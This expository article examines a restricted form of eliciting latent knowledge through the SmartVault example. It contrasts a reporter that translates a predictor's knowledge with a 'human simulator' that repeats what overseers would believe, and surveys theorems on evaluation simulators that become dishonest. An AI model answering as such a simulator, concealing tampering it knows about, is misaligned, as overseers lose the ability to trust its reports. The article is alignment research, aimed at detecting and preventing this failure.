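# Narrow eliciting latent knowledge: honesty required only on the training distribution

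## Predictors, reporters and two ways of answering questions

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows about the world, including facts that its overseers cannot see. Knowledge is "latent" when a model's internal computation represents a fact, whether or not the model's outputs reveal it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, December 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, gave the problem its name and standard form. The problem remains open. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), which builds a safety argument on honest predictions, acknowledges that ELK is "not fully resolved".

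A restricted version of the problem requires honest answers only on inputs from the same distribution as the training cases. (Christiano and colleagues also use "narrow", but for a version that limits which questions people ask.) Both the full and restricted versions are set in an imaginary vault.

### The vault

The SmartVault is a building that holds a diamond. It is full of sensors and actuators, which can work together in complicated ways to stop a burglar. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to operate the actuators, so an AI system operates them.

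The core of that system is a predictor, a model that takes the camera's video so far and a sequence of actions the vault might carry out, and predicts the video that would follow. People judge how good the outcome looks in some of these predicted videos, and a second model learns to imitate their judgments. A search procedure then goes through many action sequences, and the vault carries out the one whose predicted video scores best.

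The design works without anyone having to understand the plans, so the search can find defences that no person would have thought of. But the score depends only on the predicted video. Suppose one plan stops the burglar, while another lets the burglar leave with the diamond and feeds the camera a picture of it. If the two videos look the same, the two plans get the same score. In a simple version from Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), the thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. This kind of interference, which makes a bad outcome look good, is called tampering. The search does not penalise tampering, so where forging the picture is easier than guarding the diamond, a powerful search may well find a plan that forges it.

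More sensors would help up to a point. The owner could aim cameras at one another, or send a guard to look. Christiano and colleagues consider this sensible but don't rely on it, because a capable enough planner might defeat all the sensors together, and might incapacitate the guard and write the report in the guard's place. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which announced a contest for solutions in early 2022, describes the extreme case, in which the tampering disconnects the camera and actuators from the world and connects them to a convincing simulation, so that nothing the owner does afterwards reveals that anything is wrong.

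### The reporter

The predictor may still contain the missing fact. It correctly predicted what the camera would show after a long and complicated series of actions, some of which interfered with the camera. A predictor that computed its predictions as if the diamond were safe might get this one video right by luck, but it would be wrong about similar plans in which the tampering partly fails. To predict the video accurately for all of these plans, it has to represent the tampering somewhere in its computation.

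That is roughly what "know" means here. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no formal definition, but they list signs that together make a strong case that a predictor knows something. For example, some feature of the computation reliably tracks the fact, and this tracking is part of why the predictions are good.

They propose asking the predictor. They picture its network as first computing what is happening and then turning that into a video. A reporter is a second output branch on the same network. It reads the same internal state but answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" An honest answer is the one that the predictor's knowledge supports. With honest answers, people could reject every plan for which the answer is "no" without needing to understand how the tampering worked.

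A reporter learns from examples that people have to label. People would often mislabel complicated plans, but they can label only the cases where they can be sure what happened. Christiano and colleagues suggest letting a weak AI run the vault, so that a person who examines the video and the actions can follow everything. The weak AI sometimes tries to tamper with the camera, but so clumsily that anyone would notice, and the labels record those attempts too. The reporter's training distribution is the probability distribution that generates these labelled cases.

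After training, the designers use the reporter on the hard cases and hope it stays honest there. This seems reasonable at first, because the predictor already represents what is happening in the scene, and translating that information into human language may be the most natural way to answer a question about the scene.

### Two models of the world

Christiano and colleagues show how the hope could fail in a simple case where the predictor and the people both reason with a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that point to it. Together, these probabilities determine how likely each combination of values for all the variables is. Inference means fixing the observed variables and computing the probabilities of the others.

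The predictor's net has one node each for the first part of the video, the actions and the second part of the video. Many other nodes lie between these, and they might represent things like the voltage on a wire or whether the diamond is in the room. The predictor fixes the first part of the video and the actions, infers the rest, and takes its forecast from the node for the second part.

People have a different net, with nodes for things like the diamond's location and the state of the camera. A person who labels a training case sees both parts of the video and the actions, infers everything else from them, and answers the question from the relevant nodes.

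Christiano and colleagues concede that no real neural network is this tidy. But a predictor could work this way at least some of the time, and they doubt that a messier one would make honesty easier to train.

The desired reporter is the *direct translator*. It starts from what the predictor has inferred about its own internal nodes. For each node in the human net, it applies a function that computes that node's value from the predictor's nodes, then answers using the human nodes relevant to the question. For example, the predictor may have one node for each point in space, recording what is there, and no node for "where the diamond is". The function then searches these points for the diamond and sets the human node for its location to "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" or "out of the country".

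The feared reporter is the *human simulator*. It takes only the actions and the two parts of the video from the predictor, feeds them into a copy of the human net, makes the inferences a person would make, and answers from the result. It ignores everything else the predictor has worked out, including any tampering.

Let $x$ be the first part of the video together with the actions, $v$ the predicted second part, $z$ the predictor's internal nodes and $h$ the nodes of the human net. The direct translator infers $z$ from $x$ and computes $h = f(z)$, which is what a person *should* believe given what the predictor knows. The human simulator computes $P_{\text{human}}(h \mid x, v)$, which is what a person *would* believe after seeing the video and the actions. This expression does not include $z$. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) still uses these two terms to explain ELK.

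Christiano and colleagues have no general recipe for the translating function $f$, and they admit they cannot say precisely why one should exist. They do write out both reporters for the Game of Life, a toy world in which the cells of a grid live or die by fixed rules. The predictor holds a probability for every possible history of the grid. The people in this world see only the number of live cells in large blocks, and they think in terms of objects that flicker or move. When asked how likely it is that an object is at a given place and time, the direct translator adds up the probabilities of all histories in which the matching pattern of cells is there. The human simulator works out the counts that people would see and then what they would conclude. In this world, at least, honest translation is a definite computation that differs from simulating a person.

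### Where the two agree and where they part

In an easy case, the weak AI is running the vault when a burglar walks in. A trapdoor opens and the burglar drops out of sight. The camera shows the diamond on its pedestal throughout. The predictor's nodes represent the diamond as being on the pedestal, so the direct translator answers that it is there.

The human simulator reaches the same answer in a different way. Suppose, using invented numbers, that before seeing the outcome a person thinks the burglar has a 10 percent chance of success and, separately, that there is a one in a thousand chance that someone has rigged the camera to always show a diamond. An intact camera shows whatever is in the room. The probability that the diamond is there and appears on camera is then 0.9, and the probability that it is gone but still appears on camera is 0.1 × 0.001, or 0.0001. After seeing a diamond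 on camera, the person should be 0.9 / 0.9001, or about 99.99 percent, sure that the diamond is there. The simulator therefore answers that it is there, so both reporters are right and match the label.

The two reporters also agree on clumsy thefts. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a review of the contest entries, describes a burglar who puts up a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the room with the diamond in it, and then takes the diamond. The screen takes a second to go up on the first attempt and half as long on each attempt after that. On the first nine attempts, the camera catches the screen on its way up. A person watching the video can tell that something is wrong, and both reporters answer that the diamond is gone.

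On the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames, and the video shows an undisturbed room. The predictor's nodes still represent the diamond as being with the burglar, as they did on the ninth attempt, so the direct translator again answers that it is gone. The human simulator uses only the video and the actions. If a person can't interpret the actions, the simulator calculates the same 99.99 percent probability as in the easy case and answers that the diamond is there.

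The tenth theft differs from the ninth only in the speed of the screen. It is absent from the training data because the weak AI cannot carry out anything so subtle. A person's confidence would not have kept it out, because that person would have been confident and wrong. The stronger system that later runs the vault can carry out such a theft, and if the reporter is a human simulator, a plan that fools people on video also passes the check that was meant to catch it.

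### Why the data cannot decide

Training adjusts the reporter to reduce its loss, which measures how far its answers are from the labels. If people have labelled every training case correctly and the predictor has understood every case, the direct translator and the human simulator both give the labelled answer each time, so their losses are identical. The training data therefore do not favour either one, and adding more data of the same kind would not change this.

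Mistakes in the labels would favour the simulator over the translator, because only the simulator reproduces people's errors. Christiano and colleagues also consider ways to label harder cases, such as asking the person who planned the theft, but for each one they can still describe a version of the simulator that fits all the labels.

Training will not necessarily produce the simulator. Christiano and colleagues say only that it is not obvious which of the two would result from gradient descent, the usual procedure for adjusting a network step by step. The outcome depends on tendencies of the training process that the labels give no information about.

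Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) support this part of the argument with a proof in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They consider an evaluator who rewards answers according to the evaluator's own best guess. The evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some under conditions that training leaves out. They show that if the training method is indifferent between agents that perform optimally in training, it may produce an agent that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one. In one of their examples, a model learns to judge whether computer code is correct from labels that a human engineer supplies. Even if every label is right, the model might learn to predict the engineer's verdict instead of correctness. The difference would show only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find.

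The theorem establishes that the failure may occur, but not how likely it is. It assumes that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so the failure can arise even when translating between two different nets is not a problem. The proof also requires the training method to be indifferent to how a reporter computes its answers, so it does not cover methods that examine this computation and favour some kinds over others.

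Christiano and colleagues had already tried penalizing a reporter's complexity, its computation time and inconsistency between its answers to different inputs. For each penalty, they could describe a predictor for which training might still favor the human simulator. They call their argument against the consistency penalty "very far from watertight", but the contest brought in 197 more proposals, and the Alignment Research Center published counterexamples to all the main types.

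## What the restriction says, and other meanings of "narrow"

The failed proposals were all meant to produce a reporter that stays honest even about thefts nobody could have labelled. Restricted ELK requires honesty only on cases like the labelled ones.

### The definition

Let $P$ be the training distribution, which produces a case $x$ together with a question $q$ about it. Let $R(x,q)$ be the reporter's answer and $A(x,q)$ the honest answer. A reporter solves restricted ELK with error rate $\varepsilon$ if

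$$\Pr_{(x,q)\sim P}\big[R(x,q)\neq A(x,q)\big]\le\varepsilon.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, the reporter may depart from the honest answer in at most one in a thousand fresh cases from $P$, on average. The condition doesn't limit its answers to inputs that $P$ never produces. Christiano and colleagues mention a reporter that answers correctly unless the year is 2022, when it says "banana". They set it aside because they expect realistic training methods to avoid it. Under the restricted definition, this reporter would count as a success if $P$ never produces cases from 2022.

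Friedl and colleagues call an answer honest if no other answer is more probable given the system's own beliefs. In their example, a system reads weather reports that give temperature, rainfall and wind speed but not sunshine, and it also answers questions about sunshine. If the measurements make sunshine most likely in the system's own model of the weather, "sunny" is the honest answer, even if the day was overcast. So $\varepsilon$ limits how often the reporter departs from what the predictor believes, not how often it is wrong. A reporter with $\varepsilon = 0$ would repeat all the predictor's mistakes. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, this difference disappears if the system is capable enough and has enough information to guess correctly.

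Their definition of full ELK is far more demanding, because every answer must be honest under every change in the input distribution. Suppose the weather system learns that the wind gauge has jammed and now always shows no wind. A solution to full ELK would still give the system's best guess about the wind, which the system might infer from other measurements. If the gauge worked in all the training cases, a solution to restricted ELK could answer "no wind".

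Restricted ELK is still not trivial, because the reporter has to generalise from a sample to the distribution it came from, as in ordinary statistics. *Implications of automated ontology identification*, a response to Christiano and colleagues, points out that without any requirement to generalise, a system could memorise the labelled cases and refuse to answer anything else. That system would fail at restricted ELK, because a fresh case from $P$ is almost never an exact copy of a labelled one, and a refusal is not the honest answer.

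Under the restricted definition, the reporter does not have to generalise from easy cases to hard ones, which is the purpose of the full problem. According to *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, the predictor is included because it can learn things from sensor data that people could not have taught it through labels. The hope is that a reporter structured to look up answers in the predictor can then answer questions that people can't. The restricted definition covers only the reporter's answers, not the structure that produces them.

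### Questions, inputs and guarantees

A version of ELK can be narrow in its questions, its inputs or the strength of its guarantee, and it can have any one of these limits without the others. For example, a designer could allow only plain questions like "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" but require honest answers about any plan. Or the designer could allow vague questions, such as whether a guard was right to let a visitor in, but only about the kinds of nights in the training cases.

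The guarantee can be average-case, which limits the rate of errors over a distribution, or worst-case, which allows no errors on any input it covers. The bound $\varepsilon$ is average-case, so it can permit errors even within $P$. If burglars come through the skylight in one in a thousand of the cases that $P$ produces, a reporter with $\varepsilon = 0.001$ could be wrong about all of them, as long as it made no other mistakes.

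Christiano and colleagues also use "worst case" in a second way. They want a training method that works however large the models become and whatever they learn, so they reject a method if they can describe even one plausible predictor that defeats it. This requirement applies to the method across all predictors, whereas the bound above describes one trained reporter. One could combine them by looking for a method that achieves the bound for every predictor.

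The meaning of "narrow" varies. Christiano and colleagues apply it to questions, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also weakens the guarantee in its phrase "average-case narrow ELK". *Implications of automated ontology identification* applies the word to data. In that paper, a system learns to answer one yes-or-no question from a "finite narrow dataset", drawn from an "easy set" of cases that people can judge perfectly. The system must correctly answer "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set. It must never answer "yes" when the truth is "no", although it may answer "no" when the truth is "yes". It therefore has to be reliable beyond the narrow data it learned from.

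| Version | Questions | Inputs | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow ELK (2021) | Clear questions about concrete facts | Any, however strange | No unambiguous error that the model knows to be an error |
| Full ELK (2026 definition) | The value of any variable that the people and the system both recognise | Any | Every answer is honest |
| Automated ontology identification | One yes-or-no question | Any for which the question has an objective answer | No false "yes", and at least one correct "yes" outside the easy set |
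| Restricted ELK | Any that $P$ produces | Those that $P$ produces | Error rate of at most $\varepsilon$ |

### Narrow elicitation in the 2021 report

For Christiano and colleagues, a narrow question already means something to the people who ask it, and its right answer would be unambiguous to anyone who understood what had happened. The system does not have to settle disputes about definitions or teach people new concepts. To show that a method fails, a critic must describe a case where the model understands the question and gives an unambiguously wrong answer even though it knows the right one. A thief quickly swapping the diamond for a fake is a good test case, but a thief replacing the diamond's atoms with new carbon atoms, one by one over many years, is not, because it is unclear whether that counts as robbery.

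The most important questions are about why things look the way they do. If a video shows people living happily, the usual explanation is that they are well and the camera works. But actors, lifelike machines or a recording played in front of the lens could produce the same video. Narrow answers have to distinguish the usual explanation from all these alternatives.

One of their border cases involves a chair. An AI describes the world in terms of physical fields that change constantly, so it may not represent the chair as one lasting object. At 7:06 someone asks it, "Is this the same chair I was sitting on a minute ago?" If nobody has touched the chair, the AI should say yes. If someone secretly swapped it for an identical-looking chair at 7:05, it would be plainly wrong to say that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it. If someone instead replaced the chair one tiny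 piece at a time during that minute, people could disagree about whether it is still the same chair, and the AI does not have to settle the matter. But it would still be wrong to say that nothing had happened.

The AI does not have to explain what actually happened. If the cause is beyond human understanding, Christiano and colleagues would accept "it just happened by chance". Narrow answers can therefore leave some interference hidden. Suppose that tiny machines in Bob's brain make him say "7" when Alice asks for a random number. People treat such a choice as random anyway, so "randomness" is an acceptable explanation. But suppose a machine had replaced the part of Bob's brain that recalls facts and made him say that Paris is the capital of France. People would explain that answer by saying that Bob learned it at school, which would be false.

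### Leaving the hard questions for later

Christiano and colleagues see a good chance that narrow answers would be enough to use powerful AI safely, even though "How good are the consequences of this plan?" is not a narrow question. They argue that people can leave it to their future selves to decide what a good future would be, as long as AI systems keep them safe and give them room to become wiser. They also argue that checking whether people are safe should not involve borderline cases, because if it is unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong.

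They sketch how an AI could choose actions on this basis. A person compares the versions of themselves who might exist tomorrow, using narrow questions to find out what has happened to each. The person would probably rather hand over decisions to a version who has eaten than to one who has missed a meal. The AI predicts whom that version would choose in turn, and repeats this for many rounds. It then takes the action it predicts the last person in the chain would like most. Nobody in the chain has to judge the distant future until they are wise enough to do so.

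This could go wrong if someone manipulates a person too subtly for anyone to notice. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips picks a ten-second advertisement, and five years later a viewer decides to spend their time making paperclips. Narrow questions would not expose this. Christiano and colleagues hope to catch it by comparing the viewer with versions of the same person who saw other advertisements, almost all of whom would consider the paperclips a bad outcome. They call this their "current best guess" and expect many complications in making it precise. The case for narrow questions therefore depends on this unfinished method as well as on a solution to ELK.

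It also depends on honest answers about unfamiliar events. In the discussion of ARC's announcement of the 2021 report, Mark Xu, one of the report's authors, wrote that the AI should be able to answer questions about diamonds "no matter how alien the world gets". He argued that the world may become strange faster than people can understand it, and that clear answers to simple questions could keep their immediate surroundings understandable while they think. Ajeya Cotra, another author, gave the example of a robber who steals the diamond and hacks the camera with complicated new technology. People might not be able to follow the theft even with an explanation, but they would understand that the diamond is no longer in the room, and the AI should tell them so. Restricted ELK requires this answer only if such thefts are among the cases that $P$ produces.

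Charlie Steiner, commenting on the same announcement, worried that questions that look clear may not stay clear. Whether something is "the same diamond" depends partly on how people think about diamonds, and a powerful search may find cases where this matters. In reply to a related comment, ARC conceded that it has no precise definition of "no ambiguity", but argued that it is easy to construct cases where the diamond's fate is perfectly clear even though no person could discover it. Such cases are enough to show that a method fails, but narrow questions might still become unclear in other situations a powerful AI could create.

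A discussion prompted by *Implications of automated ontology identification* gives an example of the problem. A surgical robot has a plan that would turn a pet dog into its mirror image. All the dog's organs would work, but its molecules would be the wrong way round for any food on Earth, so it would starve. "Is the dog healthy?" is a simple question about ordinary dogs, and someone who knew nothing of this chemistry would not think to ask more. Nobody would mind if the plan did the same to a diamond, so to know which changes make a familiar question unsafe to rely on, the system would need to know what people value about the thing being changed.

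Restricted ELK avoids the puzzle because no ordinary training distribution would include a mirrored dog. But it also provides no protection if the robot proposes the operation.

### Whose training cases?

"Training cases" could mean more than one set, because the predictor and the reporter learn from different data. The reporter learns from the cases that people have labelled, and $P$ describes only those cases.

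The predictor can learn from many more cases because the camera supplies the correct answers, so nobody has to label them. Christiano and colleagues note that it may need training on increasingly sophisticated plans before it can predict the results of very sophisticated ones. It might therefore learn from thefts that a person would label wrongly, such as the one where the burglar's screen goes up between two frames.

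If restricted ELK covered everything in the predictor's training data, the reporter would also have to be honest about that theft, and the original difficulty would return.

Once the vault is in use, the search produces another set of cases. The owner needs the reporter's answers before choosing a plan, so most of these cases are plans that the vault will never carry out. The owner most needs honesty here, but a stronger AI may produce plans that appear in neither set of training data. If a plan is too unfamiliar for the predictor to model accurately, even the honest answer may be wrong.

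### What it means to resemble a training case

The word "resemble" has several possible meanings when restricted ELK is described as honesty on inputs that resemble the training cases. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* provides a useful test. Between two frames of video, a robber takes the diamond and leaves a fake that reflects light in almost the same way. Suppose that no training case contains a theft by this method, and that the vault's own machinery helps with the swap. The machinery's actions are then part of the input, so the predictor can infer what happens, but the video shows an undisturbed room.

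If resemblance means looking similar, the theft resembles the training cases, because its video could be mistaken for one from a quiet night. Someone who understood the restriction this way would expect an honest answer, but the definition does not guarantee one.

Whether a case is drawn from the same distribution, by contrast, depends on the process that produced it. The weak AI behind the training cases would never carry out these actions, so $P$ does not produce this theft, even if it often produces an identical video. The owner cannot tell from the video alone whether the guarantee applies.

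Resemblance could also mean that the same causes are at work, and by this standard too, the theft does not resemble a quiet night. On a quiet night, the picture of the diamond stays the same because light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms, but after the swap it stays the same because the robber built a fake to match. ARC argues that even a copy with every atom in the right place would not restore the normal explanation. A real diamond persists because its atoms withstand small disturbances, whereas here there was a huge disturbance and someone carefully made the result look unchanged.

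The last two meanings can give different results. Suppose every training case shows white walls and the owner then paints the vault green. $P$ never produces green walls, so the guarantee no longer applies, but the diamond still appears on camera for the usual reason. ARC similarly distinguishes inputs that are unusual in themselves from inputs that the model processes in an unusual way. A model can process a strange input normally, and the inputs it processes abnormally can include ordinary-looking training cases.

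Whether a cause is familiar also depends on how broadly one describes it. When the burglar's screen goes up between two frames, the cause is familiar in a broad sense, because the same burglar used the same trick in the slower attempts, which the training data can include. But people could see the screen go up in the slower attempts and can't in this one, so a reporter that was right about all the slower ones may still get this one wrong.

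Restricted ELK uses the distribution $P$ to define where honesty is required because this gives the error rate a definite meaning. If a reporter answers honestly in 99.9 percent of the cases that $P$ produces, the same rate applies to further cases from $P$. That inference doesn't extend to cases that merely look similar, and it would extend to cases with similar causes only if there were a reliable test for which causes matter.

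## Why the two reporters become interchangeable on the training distribution

A human simulator that is always right on cases from $P$ meets the restricted definition just as well as a direct translator does. To see why, let $L(x,q)$ be the label that people give, or would give, to question $q$ about case $x$. The argument has two premises:

1. On cases from $P$, the labels match the honest answers, so $L = A$.
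2. On cases from $P$, the trained reporter matches the labels, so $R = L$.

It follows that $R = A$ on cases from $P$, which is what restricted ELK requires. Neither premise is about how the reporter computes its answers. The reporter could be a direct translator, a human simulator, or a mixture that translates when no burglar appears and simulates when one does. If the premises hold, all three give honest answers on $P$.

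The argument fails for the theft in which the burglar puts up a screen between two frames. A person would label the diamond as safe, but the predictor represents it as gone, so the first premise is false.

Christiano and colleagues concluded that a solution to the full problem probably has to use information beyond the reporter's behaviour, because many reporters get low loss in training and some behave badly elsewhere. Restricted ELK doesn't need this information, because it covers only behaviour on $P$.

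### When the premises are only nearly true

In practice, people mislabel some cases and the reporter misses some labels. But the reporter can depart from the honest answer only if it differs from the label or the label differs from the honest answer. The probability that at least one of two things happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so

$$\Pr(R\neq A)\;\le\;\Pr(R\neq L)+\Pr(L\neq A).$$

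All three probabilities refer to fresh cases from $P$. The inequality holds even if the two kinds of error tend to occur together. The owner can estimate the first term on the right by testing the reporter against new labels. Estimating the second term, the rate of label errors, requires separate evidence.

Suppose the owner draws 10,000 fresh cases from $P$, has people label them, and finds that the reporter agrees with every label. The true rate of disagreement may still be above zero. If it is $p$, the chance of seeing no disagreement in $m$ independent cases is $(1-p)^m$, which is at most $e^{-pm}$. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, sets $e^{-pm}$ equal to a small probability $\delta$ and solves for $p$. After a test without errors, this gives the bound

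$$p\le\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{m}$$

with confidence $1-\delta$. For 10,000 cases and 95 percent confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05 and the bound is about 0.0003, or 0.03 percent. The confidence level describes the test: if the true rate were above 0.03 percent, a perfect score would occur less than 5 percent of the time.

If the labels are wrong in 0.1 percent of cases from $P$, the two terms add up to 0.13 percent. The reporter's answer then differs from the honest answer in at most 13 of every 10,000 cases, on average.

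Langford warns against the common shortcut of estimating uncertainty from the variation in the test results. A perfect score has no variation, so the shortcut gives an error rate of exactly zero, even after a very short test.

Langford's bound holds for any distribution and any classifier, so the owner can use it without knowing how the reporter works. But the reporter must be fixed before anyone tests it, and the test cases must be drawn independently from the distribution. Langford notes that nobody can verify this independence, and that in weather forecasting it is a reasonable approximation only for days that are well separated. In the vault, a hundred questions about each of a hundred nights would not count as 10,000 independent cases, because a single mistake about what happened one night could make all hundred answers about it wrong.

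### A perfect score and a nearly perfect one

The perfect score in this example is a little suspicious. A direct translator always gives the honest answer, so its answer differs from the label whenever the label is wrong. If 0.1 percent of the labels are wrong, that should happen about ten times in 10,000 cases. The chance that it never happens is $0.999^{10{,}000}$, or about 1 in 22,000. A perfect score suggests that label errors are rarer than the owner thought, or that the reporter is reproducing them, as a human simulator would.

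The bound can even be higher for the direct translator than for the simulator. If the translator disagrees with ten labels, Langford's exact method limits its rate of disagreement to about 0.17 percent, again with 95 percent confidence. Adding 0.1 percent for label errors gives a bound of 0.27 percent on how often it departs from the honest answer, although it never does. A simulator that copies every wrong label departs from the honest answer in 0.1 percent of cases, but its bound is only 0.13 percent.

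This happens because each wrong label counts against the translator twice, once as a disagreement and once as a label error. Both bounds are correct, but they don't show which reporter is more honest. The owner could learn more by examining the ten disagreements. If the labels are wrong in all ten, that is evidence that the reporter isn't copying people's mistakes.

### What remains hidden

Without label errors, even this clue disappears. New test cases from $P$, like the training data, then give no evidence for one reporter over the other, so an owner who starts with even odds will still have even odds after ten million cases.

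The restriction therefore makes the ambiguity harmless but does not resolve it. The system may still contain a human simulator, and its behaviour on $P$ would not reveal this.

*A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* describes predicting how a human would answer as a natural thing for an AI to learn, especially if its task already involves predicting people. For example, the vault's predictor might have to forecast how a guard will react to an alarm. It would then already contain some model of how people interpret what they see, which a reporter could use.

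If the reporter is a simulator, its error rate outside $P$ depends on how much the new cases differ from those $P$ produces.

### Honest, or only accurate?

It may seem odd to call a human simulator honest when it ignores most of what the predictor knows. It is like a court interpreter who reads aloud from a police summary instead of listening to the witness. If the testimony always matches the summary, the court hears an accurate account, but most people would not call this faithful interpreting.

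If an engineer altered the predictor's internal state so that it represented the diamond as gone, but left the video and the actions unchanged, the translator's answer would change and the simulator's would not. On $P$, the simulator agrees with the predictor only because people who see the video and the actions reach the same conclusion as the predictor.

*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* supports a distinction of this kind by arguing that ELK aims to give the reporter the right structure, so that it looks up answers in the predictor instead of reasoning for itself. The human simulator is one example of a reporter that reasons for itself, and others might use concepts that no person uses. Such a reporter need not be trying to look good to people. It fails on hard questions because it didn't learn enough from answering easy ones. On this view, a simulator that is right on $P$ is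 only accurate, and its wrong answers to hard questions come from ignorance rather than lying.

Christiano and colleagues judge success by the answers, not by how the system reaches them. If a system with a simulator somehow never gave an answer it knew to be wrong, it would solve even the full problem.

Friedl and colleagues also define honesty by the content of answers, but at three levels. An *answer* is honest if it reports the system's best guess. A *policy*, which is a rule for choosing answers from observations, is honest if all its answers are. An *agent* produces a policy for each distribution it might face, and is honest only if all those policies are. A human simulator that is right on $P$ therefore has an honest policy for $P$, but it is not an honest agent if it answers dishonestly on another distribution. Restricted ELK requires only an honest policy for $P$, up to the error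 rate $\varepsilon$.

### True labels and honest answers

The first premise says that the labels match the honest answers, but people can only check labels against the world. If the predictor is mistaken about a case, the true label for that case differs from the honest answer, so it counts as a label error. Let $Y(x,q)$ be the true answer. By the same reasoning as before,

$$\Pr(L\neq A)\;\le\;\Pr(L\neq Y)+\Pr(Y\neq A).$$

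The first term on the right is the rate of false labels, and the second is how often the predictor's best guess is wrong. The 0.1 percent in the example has to include both errors.

Friedl and colleagues study when true and honest answers coincide. They use causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with three kinds of node: chance nodes for facts about the world, decision nodes for what an agent does, and utility nodes for the reward it receives. The arrows into a decision node show what the agent can observe when it decides. The diagram $M^*$ describes the world as it is, and $M^A$ describes the world as the agent believes it is.

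Their example is a football referee who judges offsides by relying on linesmen who are right 99 percent of the time. If the linesmen wrongly report an offside and the referee repeats it, the call is honest but false. A second referee's linesmen are never wrong, but the referee believes that someone has bribed them. When they correctly report that a goal was onside, this referee rules it offside, which is also honest but false. The second referee had the information that the first lacked, but had a mistaken model of the world.

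In symbols, an answer $y$ to a question about a variable $Y$ is truthful if $Y=y$, and honest if, given the agent's observations $o$,

$$\Pr_{M^A}(Y=y\mid o)\;\ge\;\Pr_{M^A}(Y=\hat y\mid o)\quad\text{for every possible answer }\hat y.$$

This definition covers a system's best guesses, not its degrees of confidence. If the system is 51 percent sure that the diamond is in the room, "yes" is an honest answer, just as it would be at 99 percent. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that questions about confidence would need a different definition.

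Developers usually can't see an agent's beliefs, so they can't reward honesty directly. But they can sometimes encourage it by rewarding truth. Suppose that after the match, an infallible video review checks every call, and the referee is paid for each correct call. The referee earns most by always giving a best guess, so the calls are honest even when they are wrong.

Friedl and colleagues contrast ELK with auctions designed to reveal what people privately believe. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, each bidder does best by bidding what the object is worth to them. But this works only because the auctioneer hands over the object. The reporter gets no reward for its answers once the vault is in use, so its honesty has to carry over from training. In restricted ELK, it carries over because the reporter no longer changes and the new cases come from the same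 distribution.

### When the best guess is always true

Theorem 4.1 in Friedl and colleagues' paper gives conditions under which an agent's best guesses are always correct, so the honest policies are exactly the truthful ones. The agent must be "in a position to correctly guess" the answer, meaning that whatever it observes, one answer is the most likely and is almost always true. Friedl and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to the observations settling the answer with probability 1. The referee with 99-percent-accurate linesmen therefore doesn't meet this condition.

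The agent must also be capable enough. Friedl and colleagues measure capability by regret, the expected reward an agent loses by not following the best possible policy. They build on Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt's theorem that an agent with low regret under a wide range of changes to its environment must have a nearly accurate model of that environment.

If the agent's regret is at most $r$ under all these changes, its probabilities differ from the real ones by at most $Cr$, where $C$ is a constant for that environment. The agent's observations determine the answer, so the real probability of the true answer is 1, and the agent must give it a probability of at least $1-Cr$. When $Cr$ is below one half, the agent gives the true answer a higher probability than all the others combined, so it is the agent's best guess.

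The theorem holds for almost all environments in which the best policy depends on the distribution and the agent's decision affects its reward only directly. Answering questions about a fixed scene meets the second condition, because the answer doesn't alter the scene.

The theorem requires low regret under many distributions besides $P$, so it does not show that a system with a good record on $P$ has true beliefs. But restricted ELK only needs the predictor's best guess to be right in nearly all the cases that $P$ produces, which keeps $\Pr(Y\neq A)$ small.

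### Mistakes that a reporter can learn

In the next two theorems, an evaluator, either a person or an automatic check, rewards the agent for matching its verdict. Friedl and colleagues call an agent that reports the evaluator's verdict an *evaluation simulator*. The human simulator is an evaluation simulator whose evaluator is a person.

By Theorem 5.1, if an evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every agent that performs optimally in training is a dishonest evaluation simulator. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent observes, its best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. The theorem relies on the same conditions on the environment as Theorem 4.1.

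Suppose one in a thousand cases from $P$ is a theft on a foggy night, when people often fail to see that the pedestal is empty. The agent can recognise these thefts but can't tell which ones people will mislabel. If people mislabel 60 percent of them, the agent gets the most reward by always answering that the diamond is there. If they mislabel 40 percent, it gets the most reward by honestly answering that the diamond is gone.

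| Foggy thefts that people mislabel | Label errors, as a share of all cases | Best-paid answer in foggy thefts | Disagreements with labels, as a share of all cases | Dishonest answers, as a share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 0.06 percent | "The diamond is there" | 0.04 percent | 0.1 percent |
| 40 percent | 0.04 percent | "The diamond is gone" | 0.04 percent | 0 |

In the first row, the agent is dishonest more often than the labels are wrong, because it gives the wrong answer even in the foggy thefts that people label correctly. The dishonest share equals the sum of the label errors and the disagreements, so the inequality cannot be made tighter without further assumptions. In the second row, the inequality allows a dishonest share of up to 0.08 percent, but the actual share is zero.

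Theorem 5.1 applies to restricted ELK because the mistakes occur within the training distribution. But a single dishonest answer makes an agent dishonest in the theorem's sense, while restricted ELK tolerates an error rate of $\varepsilon$. The agent in the first row is dishonest by the theorem's definition but solves restricted ELK for any $\varepsilon \geq 0.001$. The theorem rules out perfect honesty when the labels contain learnable mistakes, and the inequality limits how much dishonesty can result.

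### Why the impossibility result does not apply

Theorem 5.2 is the impossibility result about an evaluator who is right throughout training but makes mistakes elsewhere. Its proof uses what Friedl and colleagues call goal-environment ambiguity. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are optimal for both under every training distribution. Here, the two goals are to give the true answer as well as the observations allow and to match the evaluator's verdict.

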